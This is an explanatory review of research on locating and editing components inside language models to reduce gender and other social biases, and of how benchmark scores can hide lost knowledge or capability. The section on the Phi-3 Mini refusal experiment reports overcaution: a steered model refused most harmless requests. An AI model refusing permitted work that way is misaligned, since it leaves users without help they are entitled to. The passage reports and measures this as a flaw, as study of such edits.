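Researchers know more about how language models produce some social biases than about how they produce sycophancy, partly because good test sentences for bias are easy to write. A model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". Replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" gives a sentence for comparison. This makes bias a convenient test of whether an edit can stop an unwanted behaviour without removing useful knowledge.

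### Where gender bias arises in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured gender bias in GPT-2 as a ratio:

y = P(pronoun that goes against the stereotype) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

A value of 1 means the model has no preference. For "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y was about 0.14. For "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and y was about 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

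To find the components behind this effect, they used activation patching, leaving "nurse" in the sentence but giving a component the activation it would have had for "man". They tested attention heads on sentences whose pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network.

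The neurons with the most influence on the profession sentences were in the first hidden layer and the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network. Much of the association between nurses and women therefore seems to be present in the vector for "nurse" before any attention head processes it. The association comes from training, since the total effect almost disappeared in a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights.

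Vig and colleagues did not try to remove the bias. The few components they found to have the largest effects on it also help the model choose the right pronoun for a man, so editing them could impair that ability.

### The difference between removing a bias and removing a concept

An edit to reduce gender bias should stop a model from treating a nurse as a woman by default, while preserving its ability to handle gender correctly, for example by interpreting "he" as usually referring to a man. Many measures of bias improve even if the edit removes that ability along with the bias.

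The total effect is one of them. The first row of this table uses the measured values, and the other two show what would happen under two ideal edits:

| Model | y for "The nurse said that" | y for "The man said that" | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 13.1 | 93 |
| Without the bias | 1 | 13.1 | 12 |
| Without the concept of gender | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who tried to minimise the total effect would choose the edit that destroys the concept. A test can distinguish the two edits only if it includes both sentences in which gender should affect the answer and sentences in which it should not.

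The harm from losing the concept of gender depends on the model's task. Sorting biographies by profession doesn't require the concept, but a chatbot needs it to write or translate text.

### Retraining ten attention heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, asked whether knowing where a bias arises helps to reduce it. They searched GPT-2 Small by patching heads one at a time, by cutting connections, and by training a mask that selects a set of heads together. Five heads turned up in all three searches. Most of the selected heads were in the last few layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had identified the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues think the results differ because they used sentences about professions instead of ones with two possible referents. If so, where researchers locate gender bias depends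 on which example of it they use.

They didn't ablate the heads. They fine-tuned them on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and compared the result with fine-tuning other parts of the model. Three tests measured bias. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias check whether the model finds a stereotypical sentence more probable than a similar one that is less stereotypical, and the third test used the profession sentences from the search. They also measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts ordinary text less well, and accuracy on a grammar test. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, so negative numbers mean that it got worse:

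| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Profession sentences | Perplexity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −44.2 | −3.9 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −12.6 | −3.4 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −17.0 | −3.0 |
| Ten heads chosen with the mask | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −17.5 | −2.4 |

Retraining the chosen attention heads lowered the share of stereotypical choices on CrowS-Pairs from 58 to 55 percent, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Retraining random heads had almost no effect. On WinoBias, however, retraining the chosen heads worked less well than retraining random ones, and retraining the whole model worked best. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different kinds of gender bias, which the model may represent in different components.

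Knowing where the bias was also did little to protect the model's other abilities. Retraining the chosen heads raised perplexity about as much as retraining random heads. Both did far less damage than retraining the whole model, but an engineer could get that benefit without searching for the bias.

### SHIFT and the profession classifier

The clearest success in removing a social bias comes from SHIFT, in which a person reviews the features that a classifier uses and ablates the irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get a perfect score from gender alone.

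The classifier was a single linear layer that took Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the words of a biography, as input. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a circuit of the 67 features that most affected its predictions. For each feature, they looked at the texts from a general collection that activated it most, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature fired on words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another fired on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

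They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Profession accuracy is the share of people whose job it got right. Gender accuracy is the share for whom its answer matched their gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score 50 percent on gender accuracy. The last column gives profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

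| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept-based classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
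| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

These figures also show what the edit cost. Let a be the accuracy on people who fit the pattern in the training data (male professors and female nurses) and b the accuracy on everyone else. For the first group, a right answer about profession also matches gender. For the second, it never does. Each group makes up half of the test, so

profession accuracy = (a + b)/2

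gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

Solving these equations gives a = 99.3 percent and b = 24.5 percent before the edit, and a = 92.5 percent and b = 84.5 percent after it. The ablation therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points on people who fit the pattern and raised it by 60 points on those who did not. The seven-point drop probably does not indicate serious damage, because the classifier trained on balanced data gets an almost identical 92.4 percent on the first group. The original classifier did better on that group because it could use gender as a clue.

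Retraining gives some evidence that the removal lasts. Marks and colleagues kept the 55 features switched off and retrained the classifier on the same biased data as before. This data rewarded the classifier for using gender, but its gender accuracy still fell from 54 to 52 percent, so the remaining activations probably contained little information about gender that a linear classifier could use. The test was mild because Pythia-70M's own weights stayed fixed. If they had changed too, the model might have learned another way to represent gender.

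The comparisons support using human judgement. The concept-based classifier, which relied only on how closely a biography's activations matched those for 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure", did worse than SHIFT on all three measures. When the researchers instead used labelled data to find the 55 features with the most influence on gender accuracy, overall accuracy was the same as with SHIFT, but accuracy for the worst group was 13 points lower.

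The comparison with neurons is less convincing. Marks and colleagues couldn't apply SHIFT to neurons because they found almost none that a person could interpret. But their "neurons" included coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention layers' outputs. Later work, including that of Arora and colleagues, got much better results from the neurons inside the MLP layers, so those neurons might do better in this test too.

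SHIFT also leaves the autoencoders' errors in place, along with any gender information they contain. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) redrew the circuit for this task using autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and its diagrams have separate symbols for errors that affect the answer.

Many of the features in the original circuit detect pronouns or gendered names. Ablating them removes the bias, but also much of the concept of gender from the classifier's input. This is harmless for a classifier that only has to recognise professions, but the same edit could leave a chatbot unable to use "she" correctly. The experiment shows that people can find and remove an unwanted clue from a narrow task, but it does not test whether they can remove a stereotype from a model that still needs the concept behind it.

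### What the BBQ benchmark measures

Studies of larger models often use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2021. It contains 58,492 examples, written from templates that each target a documented bias. They cover nine categories, including age, gender, race and religion, plus two combinations of categories. In one question, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old have a meeting the next morning, and the model has to say who forgot about it. It can choose either person or answer that there is no way to know.

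*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the benchmark has two versions of each question. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown" and choosing a person may reveal a stereotype. The informative version adds the missing fact, for example that the younger person forgot, to test whether a stereotype can override what the model has just read.

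*PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the benchmark, sets out the two bias scores. For informative questions, the score is

s = 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

It is 1 if every such answer follows the stereotype, −1 if every one goes against it, and 0 if the two are equally common. For ambiguous questions, the score also depends on accuracy:

s_ambiguous = (1 − accuracy) × s

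where s now comes from the model's answers to the ambiguous questions. A model that rarely guesses therefore gets a low score even if its few guesses follow the stereotype.

A score of zero can also hide serious faults. Suppose that the stereotypical answer is correct for half of the informative questions. The four imaginary models below would then get these results:

| Model | Ambiguous questions: accuracy | Ambiguous questions: bias | Informative questions: accuracy | Informative questions: bias |
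|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 40% | 0.30 | 94% | 0.12 |
| Evasive | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Ideal | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The evasive model answers "unknown" to 90 percent of all questions. That is usually right when the text is ambiguous but wrong when it contains the answer. The bias score for questions whose text contains the answer doesn't count these "unknown" responses. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for India, excludes them because it treats them as failures to answer, not as signs of bias.

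An edit might turn a model into the random guesser by damaging it. A model that had lost the concept of gender could guess at random on the gender questions, because it could no longer determine which person "she" referred to. Its bias score would be perfect because it would lack the information needed to apply the stereotype.

Accuracy on the informative questions would reveal both faults, but not their causes. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) notes that low accuracy on these questions doesn't necessarily mean a model is biased, since accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers the model chose. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "vacuous neutrality", measures both how well small models answer and how biased they are. An edit that lowers the bias score is convincing only if accuracy on the informative questions doesn't fall.

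### Steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used BBQ to test the effects of steering features that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team chose 29 features from the dictionary of 34 million. Most concerned social bias, discrimination, neutrality or politics, but the list also includes agreement, refusal and Asian food (Durmus, 2024, *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*). The researchers steered one feature at a time by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, both while the model processed the question and while it generated its answer.

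The researchers first looked for a range in which steering did not damage the model. They tested steering factors from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, which covers general knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Accuracy stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5. Beyond that range it dropped sharply, sometimes so far that the model became unusable. The team was surprised that the safe range was much the same for all 29 features. However, MMLU can miss some kinds of damage.

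Some features changed bias within this range, but not always in the direction their labels would lead you to expect. The "gender bias awareness" feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent. It also increased the age bias score by 13 percent, even though the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age.

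The team also suggests that stronger steering made the model focus too much on gender, which BBQ then counted as bias. Durmus gives the example of asking the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, some of its completions used "he" and others "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used only "she", and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession while noting that there are many male nurses. At 12, it began to discuss women in elementary teaching, which was unrelated to the request. A feature's label describes only what activates it, and even within the safe range, steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias made the model follow a stereotype that it would otherwise have avoided.

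Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", were more promising. Raising either one tended to lower the bias score in all nine categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the overall score by about 3 percent, the age score by 17 percent and the disability score by 7 percent.

Raising the neutrality feature also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, as one would expect if it made the model more evasive. The published results do not show whether the errors were extra "unknown" answers to questions that gave enough information to answer. The multiple-perspectives feature is the better candidate because accuracy held steady when the team raised it. Both features make Claude answer more cautiously or evenly, but neither removes what the network has learned about older people or nurses.

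### Political opinions and the comparison with prompting

The team also asked Claude multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points.

The effects on immigration were harder to explain. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9 points. A feature for political neutrality increased them by 24 points. The team suspects that the model's concepts are correlated, as political opinions often are among people. If so, part of the off-target effect may reflect what the model has learned about the world, and a more precise autoencoder might not remove it.

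A natural question is whether plain instructions would be any less precise. Durmus reports a small comparison with five prompts on each topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest share of conservative answers that each method produced:

| Method | Effect on the intended topic | Effect on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | 50 points | 22 points |
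| Prompts about abortion | 70 points | 35 points |
| Prompts about immigration | 51 points | 22 points |

By this rough measure, the off-target effect is between 40 and 50 percent of the intended one in all three cases. Unexpectedly, telling Claude that it was strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68 percent) than telling it that it was generally against abortion (83 percent). Anthropic concludes from these limited experiments that prompting and steering have similar precision. It didn't compare the two on BBQ, so it is unclear whether an instruction to consider several perspectives would have reduced social bias as much as steering the feature did.

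The team lists several other limitations. It tested only 29 of millions of features, and multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how the model behaves in longer conversations. It estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, which made the results noisy and could have hidden small effects. Steering also changed how the model processed the question, so applying it only to the answer might work better.

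The team suggests three alternatives meant to keep activations closer to values the model would produce by itself: rescaling a feature only where it is already active, removing its direction altogether, or changing it only when a second feature is active. Removing the direction is closest to surgical removal, but they did not try it. They say steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone who wants to deploy a steered model should evaluate it carefully first.

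### Bias directions without an autoencoder

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, used labelled examples to find directions for eight categories of bias in Mistral 7B Instruct. For each category, they took 300 BBQ questions and paired a more stereotypical answer with a less stereotypical one. They recorded the difference in activations for each pair and used the direction along which these differences were largest as a steering vector.

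They tried different strengths on a separate set of questions. Accuracy on BBQ rose up to a strength of 1.6 and then fell, while accuracy on MMLU was already 3.8 points lower at that strength. On new questions, they compared steering with three alternatives: an instruction to be fair, a method called Self-Debias in which the model checks its own candidate answers for bias, and fine-tuning on the same BBQ data. The BBQ column below averages the eight categories:

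| Method | BBQ accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Instruction | 61.1 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 46.8 |

Steering had the highest BBQ accuracy in seven of the eight categories, but for religion it did worse than all three alternatives. It improved the average result on CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, by 8.3 points. On StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, it gained only about one point and did worse than fine-tuning.

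Siddique and colleagues report one accuracy figure for all BBQ questions, which limits what their results show about bias. Half of the questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer to those is "unknown", so a model that always gave that answer would score about 50 percent. A model that answered 90 percent of the ambiguous questions and 40 percent of the informative ones correctly would score 65 percent, the same as the steered model. In their example, the model changes its answer from "David Li" to "Can't answer" when the text doesn't say which of two men was driving. That answer is correct, but a general tendency to choose it would also raise the score.

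The alternatives may also have been weak. Fine-tuning left the model scoring little better on MMLU than the 25 percent expected from guessing, and a gentler version might have done much better. One sentence about fairness lowered accuracy by 16 points, which is also surprising. Siddique and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models with at least 22 billion parameters are better at correcting themselves when asked, but they lacked the computing power to test one.

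Sparse autoencoders can also help remove a whole topic from a model. *LLM Neurosurgeon* (Patil, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that finds the features for a topic in Gemma 2-9B and removes that topic from the model's internal representations. The paper reports that this reduces bias in the targeted areas without altering the model's core functionality. But if a model can no longer represent a group of people, it may be less able to answer ordinary questions about them, even though it may also stop repeating stereotypes about them.

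### When a low bias score means lost knowledge of gender

The risk of removing a concept by mistake is easiest to see in an experiment by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They looked for a single direction for gender in eight open-weight models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters. They showed each model sentences about people, asked which gender the sentence mentioned or implied, and recorded

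disparity = P(female words) − P(male words)

They weighted the activations by these scores, so that prompts with stronger answers contributed more to the direction. Then, in one layer, they removed the part of each activation that lay along this direction.

The bias score is the root mean square of the disparity over all test sentences. The edit lowered it in every model, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

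But most of the original sentences stated the person's gender, and the researchers replaced the gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. An ideal reader would give a disparity of 1 or −1 when a sentence states the gender and 0 when it does not. If half of the sentences state it, this reader's bias score is √0.5, or about 0.71, higher than any unedited model's in the study. A score of 0.02 therefore means that the model hardly ever names a gender, even when the sentence gives one. Cyberey and colleagues define gender bias broadly, as any difference in predictions that comes from how the model represents femininity and masculinity, and note that it isn't always undesirable. By the narrower definition used here, their edit mostly removed the concept of gender rather than gender bias.

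The edit also seems to have reduced some stereotypes. The researchers asked the smallest model what job a named person had in a given industry, without mentioning gender. Before the edit, the model gave men's and women's names noticeably different jobs, with the largest gaps for titles such as "nurse", "doctor" and "software engineer". Most of these gaps narrowed after the edit. This is better evidence of reduced bias, because a name should have little influence on the answer. The test doesn't show whether the edited model could still use gender where it needed to.

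The direction also needed adjusting for new material. In a test where the same model filled in missing pronouns, most sentences appeared to lie on the female side of the direction, even when the model preferred "he". Removing the direction therefore corrected too little for these sentences, and strengthening the edit didn't help. The edit worked better once the researchers subtracted the average activation for a sample of the new sentences. An engineer could do this for a known set of questions, but doing so is harder for a chatbot that receives every kind of text.

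### Bias in realistic hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a more general form of this correction, called affine editing. Ordinary ablation sets the activation along a unit direction d to zero. Affine editing sets it to a chosen value t:

h′ = h + (t − d · h)d

Suppose that activations along a gender direction average 5 for men and 3 for women. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which is outside the range between these averages, so the model receives an unfamiliar value that looks more female than the average woman's. Setting the activation to t = 4, the midpoint, makes the two groups as hard to tell apart along that direction as ablation does, but changes the activations less.

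The same study shows that the choice of test matters as much as the choice of edit. Earlier researchers had found that simple anti-bias instructions worked well when language models assessed job candidates in controlled experiments. When the study added realistic details, such as information about the company's culture or a requirement to be highly selective, differences of up to 12 percent by race or gender appeared in models that had seemed fair. The details brought out a bias already in the models that the simpler test had missed, so an edit that passes only such a test could leave that bias in place.

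## Tests of what an edited model has lost and what it still knows

Most of the bias experiments used one or two benchmarks to check for damage. Researchers who edit models for other reasons, such as making them refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous biology, have measured the damage more thoroughly and often found it substantial. Some have also tested whether edits that do little damage remove little of what they target.

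### Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of the model's sixth layer, then examined the model's refusal of a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that reply. The team clamped candidate features to a high value and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

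They then held this feature at 10 or 12 and compared the results with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to consider safety. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Unedited | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
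| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher setting, the model refused most of the harmless WildGuard requests, and its MMLU score fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The lower benchmark scores came from wrong answers, since the team found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other, and its scores fell in every category, including mathematics.

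The system prompt barely changed the benchmark scores and stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks. But it stopped fewer single harmful requests, and it made the model refuse more of the safe requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

Forcing a feature to a high value seems to damage a model's abilities, whatever the feature's meaning. To test whether safety itself conflicts with ability, the team strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead of a safety feature. The benchmark losses were sometimes larger, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The experiment doesn't show why the damage occurs, but overlap between features is one possible explanation.

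The strength of steering also matters, since Anthropic found a range of lower strengths that left Claude 3 Sonnet's scores close to normal. Strengthening a feature is a harsher edit than ablating it, because ablation changes nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive. The Phi-3 Mini results are therefore a warning about steering, but weaker evidence of how much capability a model would lose through ablation.

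### What a benchmark score can miss

Nobody needs statistics to notice a fall from 69 to 36 percent. Smaller losses are harder to detect, and how small depends on the number of questions. The MMLU test has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70 percent accuracy on the whole test, the standard error of the score is about 0.39 percentage points. If a researcher compares the scores before and after an edit as if they came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.55 points. A drop then has to reach 1.96 times that, about 1.1 points, to be significant at the 95 percent level. For a single subject with 100 questions, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 13 points.

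Suppose an edit wipes out everything the model knew about that one subject, so that its accuracy there falls from 70 to 25 percent. Losing those 45 correct answers lowers the overall score by only 0.3 points, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the edit had done no harm. The subject's own score would show the damage, but both checks would miss a smaller drop, from 70 to 60 percent. If the researcher tested all 57 subjects separately at the 95 percent level, about three would appear to change even if the edit did nothing.

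A paired comparison is much more sensitive. The edited and unedited models answer the same questions, so most of the variation, which comes from some questions being harder than others, cancels out. What matters is how many answers change. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, then

drop = (b − c)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

If 2 percent of the answers on the full test change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error is 0.12 points, and the researcher can detect a drop of about 0.23 points instead of 1.1. In the 100-question subject, six changes from right to wrong are enough to detect a drop if no answers change the other way. If either direction is equally likely, the chance that all six changes go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent.

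This calculation needs the individual answers as well as the two percentages. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design because it uses the same 2,000 randomly drawn MMLU questions under every steering condition. If the answers were treated as unpaired, a test of that size could detect only drops of about 2.8 points or more.

Even a very precise benchmark can't detect the loss of abilities that its questions don't exercise. Each MMLU question requires only a one-letter answer, whereas writing a program or running an experiment takes many dependent steps. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9 to 99.5 percent, accuracy on single questions falls by 0.4 points. On a 200-step task where any uncorrected error causes failure, the success rate falls from 82 to 37 percent. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether the model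 can still write a coherent page.

Multiple choice can be the stricter test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and compassion, then measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the quality of its written answers on two other benchmarks. MMLU was the most sensitive of the three. One steering method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points when it promoted honesty, because it also "corrected" neutral text that needed no correction. Another kept the score within about 3 points of the original. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so a claim that its abilities are intact needs both.

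### Making a model forget biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge from models, a process called unlearning. They tested two Gemma models, each with about 2 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Because a model can get a quarter of these questions right by guessing, they kept only those it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for the first model.

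Farrell and colleagues tested a feature that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The feature's highest recorded activation was about 11. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99 percent. The answer changed only when they clamped the feature to about −18 or lower wherever it fired. The model then chose a particular wrong option with a probability above 99 percent, whereas a model that had forgotten the answer ought to guess. As they point out, replacing one answer with another is quite different from destroying the knowledge.

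Clamping 10 to 20 features made the second model fail a significant share of its questions. The team compared this edit with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that distorts a model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on ordinary text. For a similar amount of forgetting, the feature edit reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it did less damage to the prediction of web text. The MMLU check covered four subjects and used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the answer options in every order (300 for the second model and 97 for the first). These are the questions that the model answers most reliably, so the check could easily miss damage to less secure knowledge.

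A control experiment raises a further doubt. The team kept the original features as triggers, but whenever one fired, they pushed the activations along the direction of a randomly chosen feature. In the first model, this worked just as well as the original edit, which may therefore have detected biology and disrupted the model whenever the topic came up. In the second model, random directions worked much less well, so the biology directions themselves mattered.

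The size of the dictionary may explain part of the collateral damage. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about fictional authors and then suppressed the features most specific to one author. They measured

selectivity = rise in loss on the target author / rise in loss on the other authors

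Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000 features raised selectivity from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.1 to 6.1 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but lowered it slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0. In most of the larger models, the target author shared fewer features with the other authors as the dictionary grew, which is consistent with a bigger dictionary separating them better.

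Selectivity is a ratio, though, so it does not show the size of the effect. Losses of 0.5 and 0.1 give a selectivity of 5, and so do losses of 0.005 and 0.001. The facts were also artificial, and the models had only just learned them. Hatua and colleagues chose them so that the target would not be entangled with anything the models already knew, and they expect real requests to have less clear boundaries.

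### Turning features down instead of off

Most of these edits treat a feature as a switch. But a feature that responds to several concepts may respond at a different strength to each. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used this to design an edit that suppresses an activation only as far as it seems to come from the unwanted concept. If f_c(x) describes how common the activation x is on text about concept c, and all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that x came from the target is

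π(x) = f_target(x) / Σ_c f_c(x)

and the edit replaces x with (1 − π(x))x. Suppose that there are two concepts, sport and business, and that a certain activation is three times as common in sports news. Then π is 0.75, and an edit to remove sport keeps a quarter of the activation. Activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average stay as they are, because the estimates there are unreliable.

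The team tested this on five classification tasks. They scored each edit by its selectivity, here meaning the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others, and by the rise in perplexity. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B with one of its larger autoencoders, which has about 65,000 features:

| Task | Selectivity, switched off | Selectivity, turned down | Perplexity rise, switched off | Perplexity rise, turned down |
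|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0 points | 30 points | 1.71 | 0.34 |
| News topics | 60 points | 60 points | 4.76 | 0.23 |
| Emotions | 12 points | 23 points | 5.46 | 0.08 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 28 points | 40 points | 3.89 | 0.11 |
| Names of people and places | 38 points | 51 points | 3.05 | 0.16 |

Switching features off degraded the model's handling of the target part of speech, such as nouns, no faster than its handling of other parts of speech. On news topics, switching features off was as selective as turning them down, but it harmed text prediction about twenty times as much.

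With the gentler edit, sparse autoencoder features gave more selective results than the model's own neurons (again, coordinates of a layer's hidden state) in 38 of 40 comparisons, but with complete ablation they did so in only 19 of 40, no better than chance. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem to help mainly when the edit takes account of how strongly their features fire.

This is compatible with Farrell and colleagues' finding that even setting features to zero was too weak. They changed between one and 50 features, while Fereidouni and colleagues adjusted activations across a whole layer, and many small reductions can have a greater effect than one complete ablation. However, the whole-layer method requires labelled examples of the target and of the concepts to be spared, which are easy to supply for nouns and verbs but harder for manipulation.

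### Low-rank edits to the weights

Another way to spread an edit out is to train it. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that a capability rarely belongs to particular components, and that it is better to look for a small change spread over all the weight matrices. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

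W′ = W + (α/r)BA

With the rank r set to 2, the added part can respond to only two directions of the layer's input and write to only two directions of its output. Training lowers the following quantity over pairs of right and wrong answers:

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The aim is for the model to assign equal probability to the right and wrong answers. Three penalties keep the added weights small, most of them near zero, and their effect on general text weak. The formula has no floor at zero, so only these penalties and the length of training prevent the wrong answer from becoming more likely than the right one.

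In Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 points on five tasks, including translation, moral reasoning and completing a sentence with the right name. Average accuracy on 24 other tasks was 50 percent before editing and between 47 and 50 percent afterwards, and perplexity hardly changed. Eight other methods did worse, and on the name task some of them raised perplexity from 11 to over 100. The comparison favours SCALPEL, however, because several of the other methods only locate important components, and the team paired them with a crude edit that added noise to those components.

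The test sets were also small, with 20 to 40 questions per task, a tenth of each task's 200 to 400 examples. With 40 questions and 70 percent accuracy, an unpaired comparison can detect only drops of about 20 points or more. Accuracy on common-sense reasoning fell by 21 points with a rank of 2, but by only 3 points with ranks of 1, 4 and 8. Fu and colleagues read this as evidence that two dimensions suit most capabilities best, but chance could produce the same pattern. The finding that other abilities survive is firmer, since it rests on about 1,200 questions, and it held in six models with up to 9 billion parameters.

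SCALPEL permanently edits the model's weights, but it trains the model not to distinguish a given right answer from a given wrong one. None of the main experiments included retraining the model to restore the ability.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

SCALPEL needs labelled examples and a training run, which makes it a close relative of ordinary fine-tuning. So it is fair to ask what features add to the methods that developers already have. *AxBench* put this to a large test with two Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 concepts per layer tested, every method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

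score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question gets nothing. The average scores were:

| Method | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction from examples) | 0.543 |
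| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

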